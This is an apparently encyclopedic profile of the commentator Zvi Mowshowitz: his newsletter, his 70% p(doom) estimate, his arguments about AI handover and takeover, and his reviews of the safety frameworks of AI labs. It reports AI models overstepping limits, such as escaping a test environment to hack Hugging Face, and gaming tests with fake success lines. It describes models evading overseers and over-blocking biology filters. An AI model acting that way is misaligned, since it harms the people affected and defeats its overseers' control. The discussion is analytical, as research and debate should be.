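# Zvi Mowshowitz's positions on AI risk, AI companies and regulation

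## The writer, the newsletter and its readers

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in a newsletter called Don't Worry About the Vase. He publishes about five posts in a normal week. One is a very long digest of the week's AI news, a series he began in early 2023 that had reached number 197 by 3 December 2026. He expects that if companies continue as they are, they will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and that this will probably end in catastrophe. The danger is usually called existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. His opinions of AI companies and proposed AI laws mostly follow from that expectation, which some of his readers do not share. He also reports on many other subjects.

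### Background

Mowshowitz earned a mathematics degree at Columbia University and first became known as a professional player of Magic: The Gathering, a strategy card game in which players build their own decks. He won the Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He also worked in the gambling industry in Las Vegas, traded at Jane Street Capital, and co-founded and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015.

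Mowshowitz's writing draws on games and markets. He has written guides to prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and to the Kelly criterion, a formula for deciding how much to stake on a bet. In *AI #196*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) complained about the news that had piled up during a holiday and linked to a prediction market about his own vacations. In *Monthly Roundup #48*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he did well at trading partly because he never got bored enough to make bad trades. "I only wanted the alpha", he writes, using the traders' word for a return above the market's.

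He also belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better and catch their own errors. They took much of their method from a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped that people who learned to think well in general would also think well about AI. Mowshowitz therefore writes as a member of a community that was arguing about dangerous AI long before chatbots, not as a neutral reporter who took up the subject in 2023. He sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, one of the community's institutions. He does not call himself an effective altruist, meaning someone who tries to do the most good they can with their money and career. The two groups overlap and outsiders often confuse them, but Mowshowitz regards effective altruism as a separate culture with different norms.

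The blog began with essays on reasoning. In April 2020 Mowshowitz started a weekly post on Covid, more or less by accident, and the AI digests are also weekly.

### How the newsletter works

Each weekly digest starts with useful things people are doing with language models, moves through new products, money, jobs and politics, and near the end covers the chance that AI kills everyone. The section titles are running jokes. The issue of 26 November 2026 had 31 of them, from "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" to "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", followed by a section for people who are less worried and one for jokes. Mowshowitz prints the sections he thinks most important in bold and tells readers to skip freely.

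*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a fair sample of the newsletter. It opened with cryptography. American security agencies had put out a joint statement on recent advances, and eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were urging a quick move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz told readers to upgrade, and he postponed a full account until the facts were clearer. He did already draw one lesson, that AI will gain abilities nobody listed beforehand, so anyone who says it will only ever do certain things is starting from a bad premise. He added that some of those abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if the closed models of American firms did not have a large lead. The developer of a closed model keeps its trained parameters private, whereas the developer of an open-weights model publishes them, so that anyone can download,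 run and alter the model.

Next came a product verdict. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's newest frontier model, a term for one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Mowshowitz found it more intelligent than its predecessor and in many ways less useful, and said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic makes. (He is thus a daily customer of one of the companies he judges. Most people who write about AI are in the same position.)

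In the same opening pages, Mowshowitz considered whether humanity would end up handing its future over to AI even if alignment worked, meaning that AI systems pursued the goals their developers or users intended. He argued that even then nobody has a good plan for what to do with a superintelligence, and that building one without a plan would be "kind of insane". A full essay was to follow the next day. He also called a proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, "extremely terrible and mistaken". The proposal was to design AI systems without whatever might give them a claim to rights. He gave his reasons in one long sentence and left the full discussion to the following week. Because the newsletter is written quickly, a judgement in a digest's opening summary may come before the analysis meant to support it, which matters when quoting one.

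Mowshowitz gives topics too big for the digest their own posts. In the second half of November 2026 alone, these covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a long interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the system card for GPT-6.2, the document in which the developer reports what it tested in the model and what it found. Mowshowitz also specialises in reading company documents. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) led with a sentence from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which a reader of financial news could easily have missed. Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. That definition comes from the company's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

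Mowshowitz tends to build his essays around quotations. He reproduces a passage from a document or an opponent, sometimes several paragraphs long, answers it, and goes on to the next. He treats bills the same way, explaining what each provision would do in practice. This lets readers see what he is answering, though the quotations may not be exact. On the page describing Don't Worry About the Vase, he says that he corrects typos, condenses quotations for length and moves paragraph breaks, usually without marking the change, and he advises readers to check the original where it matters. He also says that he cannot fully check every fact, and that he does not know whether he makes too many errors or too few. Too few would mean that he was spending too long on checking. He makes corrections in the online version, so errors may remain in the copies emailed to subscribers.

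His rules for sources are more lenient than a newspaper's. A source may declare a remark off the record after making it, and he will try to oblige anyone who asks him to stop mentioning them altogether. Presumably more people talk to him as a result, but readers cannot tell what he has left out.

### What readers have made of it

The most useful testimony about the newsletter comes from an opponent, the AI policy writer Dean Ball. In early 2024 Ball published an article attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Mowshowitz thoroughly criticised the article, and Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024). Ball first recommended the newsletter to anyone who wants to follow AI in detail, called Mowshowitz "consistently thoughtful and probing", and put his output at well over 10,000 words a week. He also said in the piece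 that the two disagreed profoundly about existential risk.

In the rest of the rebuttal, Ball complained that Mowshowitz had portrayed him as opposed to all AI regulation, when he had argued in print for some. He said Mowshowitz had also misread what the bill required before training began, and had summarised the bill without mentioning that a false safety claim could count as perjury. He disliked the tone too, as Mowshowitz had likened him to the boy who cried wolf and got his name wrong. Ball conceded that his own warning about open models should have been worded more narrowly.

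Of these complaints, the one about omission deserves the most attention, because people do use Mowshowitz's summaries in place of the documents. For example, under a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a commenter named Aaron Roth raised a doubt about SB 1047 based on "Zvi's blogpost" and said that he had not read the law himself. Mowshowitz supported the bill, but his summary was evidently complete enough to give a sceptic grounds to doubt it. However, readers who rely on the summary as Roth did will not consider a provision that it omits.

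In 2024, while SB 1047 was on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, Aaronson used his post *In Support of SB 1047* to refer readers to Mowshowitz, among others, for a detailed account of what the bill did and the arguments on each side. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had gone further that May in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He said that he had started out sceptical, as he would be of anything from the California senate, and credited Mowshowitz with finding that "it's actually a pretty good bill" and that critics were misdescribing it. Alexander thought the evidence was good enough to show that many of the critics were lying or close to it, and told readers to check against the bill's text.

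These two endorsements count for less than Ball's because both men backed the bill, Alexander is a central figure among rationalists, and Aaronson had just finished two years at OpenAI, working alongside its safety researchers. The economist Arnold Kling is a somewhat more distant admirer. In *To My Readers*, he discusses public intellectuals who think carefully and puts Mowshowitz among the writers he has been citing most.

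Mowshowitz is blunt even with Alexander, who supports him. In November 2026 he published a reply to one of Alexander's essays under a title calling it "Deeply Confused". He is constantly this blunt, and others quote his remarks. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some people suspected a publicity stunt. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, argued that OpenAI had turned the breach to commercial advantage but had not staged it. To support the second claim, it quoted "prolific AI blogger" Mowshowitz: "the Hugging Face attack was not a marketing pitch you morons."

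Mowshowitz warns new subscribers that he writes a lot and that much of it is dense, and tells them to feel free to skip parts.

### Money and other roles

Don't Worry About the Vase is free to read. Paid subscribers get nothing extra, and Mowshowitz asks people not to pay unless they want to and can afford it. He also consults, at $1,000 an hour or $500 for some non-commercial projects, and clients can commission a post at the same rates. He says he turns down work he thinks would do net harm, and that he is under no confidentiality agreement whose existence he must hide.

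He also founded Balsa Research, a small think tank that has little to do with AI. Its main target is the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for vessels built, owned and crewed by Americans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reprinted a fundraising letter in which his colleague Jennifer Chen wrote that Balsa was mostly one person until a policy analyst joined in Washington in May 2026. She wrote that it receives about $100,000 in a typical year and received $280,000 in 2025. When the government suspended the Act for petroleum products in 2026, Balsa tracked the ships that qualify under it and found that they were still fully employed, even as dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade.

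Mowshowitz does not favour regulation in general. He spends money and effort trying to repeal a shipping regulation, and he has campaigned for looser rules on housing. Ball noticed this in 2024, remarking on the irony that he and Mowshowitz probably agreed about housing and nuclear power. Mowshowitz's case for regulating AI therefore has to rest on something particular to AI.

His work recommending grants raises harder questions about independence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him as one of twelve people who evaluated applications in 2025 for Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk. By July 2026 he had taken part in four of the fund's rounds. The most recent still had over 200 applications after a first cut. He wrote that nobody could keep that many in their head and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

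That month he joined a second scheme, Lightcone Commons, as an evaluator. Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs the platform, explained in *Lightcone Commons* how it would work. Each evaluator ranks projects by how much good the next dollar would do at each. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, or pick projects themselves, and those who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected about $20 million in the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it and around $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Yudkowsky was among the other evaluators.

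Evaluators receive a fee of 2% of the money donated on their advice, with reductions for very large donors. This gives Mowshowitz an income that depends on wealthy donors trusting his judgement. He expects some of those donors to come from the companies he writes about. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave as one reason for the launch that people would soon be able to sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI and would want to give away some of the proceeds. Nothing here shows that this prospect has biased his judgement of either company, but it does give him a financial interest. He has disclosed that interest only in the sense that the fee and the expected donors are both public knowledge.

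Mowshowitz worried instead that handing out money could spoil his "epistemic environment", by which he meant roughly that people who want a grant have a reason to tell an evaluator what he wants to hear. He reported that this had not happened during his rounds for Tallinn's fund, which made him less worried, and promised to keep watching for it. He is badly placed to judge this, since he would not notice successful flattery. His remedy was to keep reminding himself that donors trust him because he spends his time understanding things and writing them up.

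## Why Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably end in disaster

Mowshowitz thinks developers may build a superintelligence that pursues goals nobody chose and that nobody can stop. He expects trouble even if researchers solve alignment and AI systems obey their owners perfectly. He thinks competition would then push people to give those systems one decision after another, until humans no longer controlled anything important.

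### The 70% estimate

People who work on AI risk often state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Mowshowitz gave his as 60% in an August 2023 interview with Theo Jaffee. In April 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, he told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that it had risen to 70%. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that reasoned very well but made things up and then defended them. Mowshowitz thought models behaved worse the more developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. The companies did not seem especially concerned to him, and he saw just as little effort going into the political question of who would steer the future.

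By September 2025, human-level AI looked somewhat further off to Mowshowitz because GPT-5 had turned out to be an ordinary step forward. But he also saw bad news, as he explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. The US government had legalised the sale of Nvidia's H20 AI chips to China and might allow the sale of a much stronger one. The Energy Department was fighting wind power and, to a large extent, solar power and batteries. The evidence against reinforcement learning had also grown. On balance, he leaned towards raising his estimate of the chance of disaster, but not enough to say 80%, and he thinks nobody can justify more than one significant figure. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he was still reasoning from 70%.

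He set no deadline for the figure and did not define doom exactly. Just after giving it in 2025, he listed ways to lose that included a coup, a malignant emperor and a gradual loss of human influence, so he evidently counts outcomes other than extinction as doom. He also allows for the possibility that superintelligence takes a long time, which he called the best reason for optimism apart from uncertainty. Much of the remaining 30% reflects the chance that his own thinking is wrong and the fact that other people keep being more hopeful.

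Mowshowitz gave all these numbers in conversation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his posts are canon and that interviews are what he thinks off the cuff, so the exact wording of a spoken answer should not carry much weight.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Mowshowitz says in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* that people constantly make the mistake of treating human ability as the upper limit. He imagines a superintelligence as a mind that matches the cleverest human at every thought, has access to the world's information, thinks orders of magnitude faster and runs as many cooperating copies of itself as it likes. He compares doubting that such a mind could get its way to expecting to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen because Carlsen starts two pawns down.

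He is less extreme about dates. When the economist Tyler Cowen called o3 artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, Mowshowitz disagreed and said it was mainly better at using tools. In September 2025 he cut his estimate of the chance that such AI would arrive that year by a factor of ten or more, and lowered his estimates for 2026 and 2027. A year later he argued that each stage in the history of the universe has taken about a tenth as long as the one before, so anyone who expects twenty more uneventful years should explain why. This argument is weak because people choose the stages with hindsight. His better evidence is that by April 2025 AI companies were already using their models to develop the next ones faster. He fears a loop in which each model trains its successor and the cycle shrinks from a month to a week.

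Mowshowitz's main evidence for his claim that present methods do not produce reliable alignment is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI had given its models a cybersecurity test, and they spent days breaking out of the test environment and into another company's systems to get the answers. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that the model would have known within seconds, if asked, that nobody wanted this, but it never considered the question. Writers on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, were describing this kind of failure in 2008. He had not foreseen the carelessness. The supposedly sealed environment had an internet connection, and nobody looked at it for a week.

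Mowshowitz expects that if developers rely on many imperfect safeguards at once to manage such systems, as Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has roughly proposed, the safeguards will tend to fail together. If five safeguards each catch 90% of bad actions and fail independently, one bad action in 100,000 gets past all five, but if they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. Today's models cheat on programming tests in silly ways, for example by adding a line that reports success, and people catch them. He argues that a model that can predict its overseers will cheat only when it expects to get away with it. Developers would then stop catching the cheating at about the time the model became dangerous. This argument assumes that models will learn to predict their overseers before the overseers, who will have AI help of their own, learn to catch them, which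 nobody has shown yet.

The sharpest disagreement comes from David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, of the British research agency ARIA. His p(doom) was once around 70% and is now below 5%. He thinks that constitutional training, in which a developer teaches a model principles and character, is working, and that customers will punish companies that rely on reinforcement learning instead. Mowshowitz also puts much of his hope in constitutional training, but he pointed out that Anthropic already combines it with reinforcement learning and that Claude "did not cover itself in glory". He doesn't trust the market either. GPT-4o flattered people so much that some users still demand its return, and everyone put up with o3's lies because it was the best reasoner available. He concluded that buyers want reliable models but care more about capability.

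He also rejected Davidad's arithmetic. He argued that a 95% chance of alignment means p(doom) is at least 5%, and could be higher because people can still lose control of a world full of obedient AI.

Mowshowitz is nonetheless more hopeful than Yudkowsky. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. The institute often compares alignment to a moon landing, arguing that a rocket nobody knows how to aim will miss. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks it may be possible to build a system that wants to find the moon and corrects its own course. He adds that he is not a machine-learning expert and that readers should be very skeptical of his technical ideas. The two views are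 also closer than they look, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues describe what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whereas Mowshowitz's 70% estimate includes futures in which nobody does so for a long time.

### How obedient AI could still take over

Mowshowitz's argument about competition starts from the premise that an agent more capable than its owner gets better results the more freedom it has. He concludes that owners who want results will keep giving their agents more freedom.

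Suppose two freight companies start at the same size and use the same obedient AI to set prices, plan routes and sign contracts. The first requires a manager to approve every decision and grows by 5% a year. The second lets the AI act immediately and grows by 25% a year, despite losing some money to the AI's mistakes. After ten years the second company is nearly six times as large as the first and does 85% of their combined business. Long before then, the first company's owners will probably have dropped the approvals or sold the company. None of this requires the AI to disobey anyone or any owner to choose badly. A government could require human approval everywhere, but its companies would then lose business to foreign ones.

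The example works only if requiring human approval does more harm than good. At present, approval often helps more than it hurts, and Mowshowitz said in 2025 that the world would mostly be fine even if everyone had an open copy of o3. His argument is about AI so much more capable than its human reviewers that they can only slow it down.

Humans who lost their influence might still keep their wealth, as shareholders collect dividends from companies they could never run. Mowshowitz doubts that this would last. He told The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps a tenth of people in tech actively want AI to take over, so some owners would set their systems free on principle. Others would do it for profit, as some Roman slaveholders did when they let slaves earn their freedom. The freed systems would outcompete the rest and gather resources until humans lacked what they need to survive. This is the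 most speculative part of the argument. It requires courts and governments to stop enforcing human ownership, or to become so dependent on AI that they no longer can.

Concentrating power could prevent the race. A single authority would not have to be perfectly efficient and could keep AI out of some areas of life, but a particular group of people would then rule. If nobody has that power, nobody controls the outcome. "None of these decisions are good. All of them sound terrifying," Mowshowitz said on The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks people tend to guard against whichever of these two dangers they understand and ignore the other.

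Mowshowitz claims that many different chains of events, with aligned or misaligned AI and with concentrated or scattered power, end with humans losing control. Cowen objected in a March 2023 blog post that every particular future, including AI catastrophe, is a distant possibility. That would be a good reply to a prediction of one chain of events, but it doesn't answer a claim about many. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, forecast in August 2026 that "with even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz answered that good odds require much more than that, including almost unprecedented international cooperation, and that the companies were not managing even moderate prudence.

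### The argument against handover

In the autumn of 2026 these worries came to be discussed under the name "handoverism", which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should give control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had earlier quoted someone who builds AI at a large company and who saw a handover as the only possible outcome once superintelligence exists. He did not want it, but thought it much better than everyone dying. According to Williams, Teslo guesses that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

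In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that future but admits that, in a world with superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon collapse. He concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as doomed. He calls the companies' position "The Plan is No Plan" because, he says, their leaders know that people do not want a handover, talk vaguely about democracy, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs. As in the previous day's digest, he considers the lack of a plan reason enough to stop, and he thinks nobody has grounds to believe they could align a superintelligence anyway.

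Mowshowitz tested this argument against the best alternative he had seen, a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable of endangering the world. Mowshowitz called the post excellent for its type. But Barak expects the current path to fail, and his alternative requires a limit on the speed of progress that he does not know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz also quoted roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who observed that organisations of every kind succeed by giving more of themselves to machines, as in the freight example.

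Mowshowitz accepts some delegation of decisions to AI. When Axios reported complaints that people at Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some decisions to AI, he called the framing uncharitable, since his own coding assistant was making decisions for him at that moment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintains that good practice can make the risk from AI very small. Amodei denied wanting a handover, and Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

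The argument has two difficulties. First, Mowshowitz said in April 2025 that a lot of his hope lay in using AI to find better solutions to these problems, which sounds much like the hope he now mocks. He can answer that he meant help from weaker systems, before the point of no return, but the companies could say the same. Second, not building superintelligence also needs a plan. Rival companies and governments would have to hold back together for as long as the danger lasts, and the competition that makes him doubt the other plans would work against this one too. He had been more cautious in August 2025, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would advocate a global pause if AI research were automated on a large scale, or if there were a biological or cyber threat that nobody could beat by releasing a better model first.

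### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore figures like 70%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have only their judgement to go on. Insurers can use records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate asteroid risk because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters' judgements also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 0.38%.

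A good forecasting record would not settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. This shows that people can exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing, but it has little bearing on Mowshowitz, who is not claiming a tiny risk. Their other points do apply to him, because he has no comparable cases or tested theory to base his estimate on, and he belongs to a community in which, they suspect, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment.

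He concedes part of this when he refuses to give a second digit and admits how much of his estimate comes from deferring to others. The rest reflects how convincing he finds his own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government could not justify a costly law to its citizens by citing such an estimate. It would have to defend the premises, which people can examine without agreeing on a number.

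The economist and columnist Tim Harford raised a more practical doubt after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks whether swapping such estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never thought hard about whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. He suggests that a science-fiction writer would have helped the company more than a graph. His criticism applies less to Mowshowitz, who mostly argues about how events might unfold and gave his figure in 2025 because Labenz asked for it.

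Harford also reports a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Mowshowitz's figure is not directly comparable, because it has no end date and includes outcomes in which nobody dies at first. But these differences probably explain only part of so large a gap.

### The dispute with accelerationists

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, with little or no restriction. The investor Marc Andreessen made a harsh version of their moral argument in 2023, when he wrote that allowing deaths that faster AI would have prevented is a form of murder.

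Mowshowitz replies with a thought experiment he described on The Cognitive Revolution. In 2020, someone offers you a deal that would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, on the condition that you only ever use models three months behind the frontier. He would accept at once, since he would get the same future three months later. The delay would matter much only if progress were about to become explosive, and anyone who expects that has already accepted the main reason for worrying about safety.

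The delay would still lead to some deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI will eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a three-month delay means 150,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points would save about as many lives on average, so the delay is a good trade even for someone with a very low p(doom). The case for a thirty-year halt depends much more on p(doom). If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the halt means 900 million more deaths, and it is worth that only if it lowers the risk by more than 11 percentage points. Someone with a p(doom) of 70% can believe that it would, but someone at 5% cannot, because the risk could fall by at most 5 points.

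Any such deal also depends on whether the delay makes anyone safer. Mowshowitz thinks holding back public releases might not, because companies would keep using stronger models internally while everyone else saw less of what was coming. He would rather limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models.

Accelerationists also fear that caution about AI will lead to general stagnation. On the economics podcast EconTalk, Mowshowitz said the debate was shallow because people assume one must be either for or against technological progress. He had developed the idea in a 2023 essay, *The Dial of Progress*, where he argued that people behave as if society had a single dial, so that any worry about AI turns down everything else. He wants to set the dials separately, which is why he campaigns on shipping and housing and has complained that the Energy Department would leave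 America short of power. He discussed the shipping and housing campaigns, along with environmental review, in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* in 2024.

He makes a similar distinction within AI, between everyday use and a race to superintelligence. In 2025 Labenz asked him to choose between raising the raw intelligence of models and helping Mechanize, a start-up that wanted to automate ordinary work. He chose Mechanize "for sure", but warned that its tools might speed up AI research too. Everyday use makes people richer and can give them more time to think, while a race to superintelligence would reduce that time. He also shares some of the accelerationists' distrust of regulators. He opposes laws that prescribe training methods, because governments are slow to undo a rule that turns out badly.

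The last accelerationist argument is that if America slows down, China will win. Mowshowitz's premises imply that neither country would win a race to build something that neither can control. That reply persuades only people who already accept his premises, but he has also given more practical answers since 2023. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* (July 2023), he said that one of the biggest barriers to cooperation was that people assumed it was impossible and did not try. In August 2026 he proposed letting American companies make safety agreements without fear of antitrust law, then opening similar channels to China and preparing the equipment to verify a deal.

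Mowshowitz also wants to preserve America's lead, which is why the chip sales to China alarmed him in 2025. This conflicts with his aim of reaching an agreement with Beijing, since export controls give Beijing a reason to distrust an American offer. Labenz, who agrees with him on most things, was unsure that he was right about the H20 chip. China was turning the chips down at the time and building its own industry for the sake of national security. Export controls may therefore hold China back for only a few years, and Washington would have to reach an agreement within that time.

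## Judgements on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. Mowshowitz has reviewed all three since 2023, and he repeats the same requirements in his reviews. A company should set its danger thresholds before it builds a model that might cross them, and it needs tests that can detect when a model does. It must commit to stop if it cannot make the model safe. Outsiders need reason to believe it will keep this promise when rivals are close behind and stopping would cost billions.

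None of the original frameworks met all of this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause whenever its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. But it left the levels for the most dangerous models undefined, and Mowshowitz was still complaining about this in June 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. He said it was better than he had expected, but he thought its highest thresholds were too high and that everything depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included early-warning tests, but the company did not commit to stopping if a model triggered one and would only then work out its response.

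Two of the companies have since weakened their promises. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Mowshowitz also objected that the revision covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy drops the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a threshold clearer or stricter, but a threshold is not really fixed if the company can change it as its models approach it.

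### A decision about biology

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. Two months later it had to make the same judgement about Mythos 5.2.

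Its testers had people use the model on research problems, one of them about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

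In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agreed, because the improvement was modest and probably had not pushed the model over the threshold. But the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and he wanted to know how much higher the results would have to go to cross it. He described the procedure as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he said it usually produces good decisions.

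He was also not convinced that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in advance. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. If a user finds one after release, a model that fell short of the threshold in honest tests could become much more dangerous without any further training. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem as one limit of its misalignment assessment, since capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

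Mowshowitz was much less forgiving about the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and headed his objection "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold, even though METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had just estimated that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. Anthropic's filing to sell shares had contained similar evidence.

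Anthropic gets only weak support from a separate review of the model, in which METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR made those observations in September, before finishing the later study, which drew on much more internal information. A model can also speed up research a great deal without fully automating it.

### Calvin's charges and Amodei's answer

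In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, citing nine complaints. Dario Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz called the reply "amazingly great" as an act of openness and went through the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 27 October.

Calvin's first four complaints were about speed. He said that Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was spending heavily to accelerate its research, and that Claude was now "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated the call to "pace the frontier", his term for limiting how fast the most capable models advance.

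Calvin objected to the change in version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy and to a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. He described the framework as weaker and said it contained nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

The rest concerned what Anthropic had told the government and the public. After Claude hacked strangers, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than the model's goals, then walked the letter back. It said that "you can't do safety from second place". It also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden much state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these three better. Mowshowitz also understood him to think that a company should expect to make some such mistakes.

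Amodei offered his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money or political goodwill:

- It supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put strict biology filters on its models and delayed the release of Mythos.
- It clashed with the Department of War, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.
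- It published long safety reports and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had required sacrifices and did not think any of them was a scheme. He added that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see, which makes those choices weaker evidence of its character. The biology filters are also a mixed case, because they evidently required a sacrifice that Anthropic later made much smaller. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filters blocked so much harmless work that Anthropic cut the number of blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August. It continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

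Amodei's list shows that Anthropic often gives something up for safety, but it does not answer the complaint about the scaling policy. A commitment to stop is meant to bind the company when it would rather continue. If the policy is flexible enough to let Anthropic continue then, outsiders have little to rely on except its leaders' judgement.

Mowshowitz concluded that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He credits Anthropic with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a safety culture that he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. In November he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its current models was low, an assessment the company had raised from "very low" after the summer's incidents. He says that how good Anthropic looks depends on how hard the problem is. If sincere concern and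 excellent operations would be enough, Anthropic has some bad operations to fix and probably could. If the problem is much harder, "things look rather grim for everyone".

### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies building frontier models by its "race to the top", a strategy of adopting safety practices that rivals feel pressure to copy. Amodei told Calvin that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he gave an example. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he said, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

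Mowshowitz likes this. His reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 2 December, raises only the small worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they do not care about, and so mislead the other company about what attracts staff.

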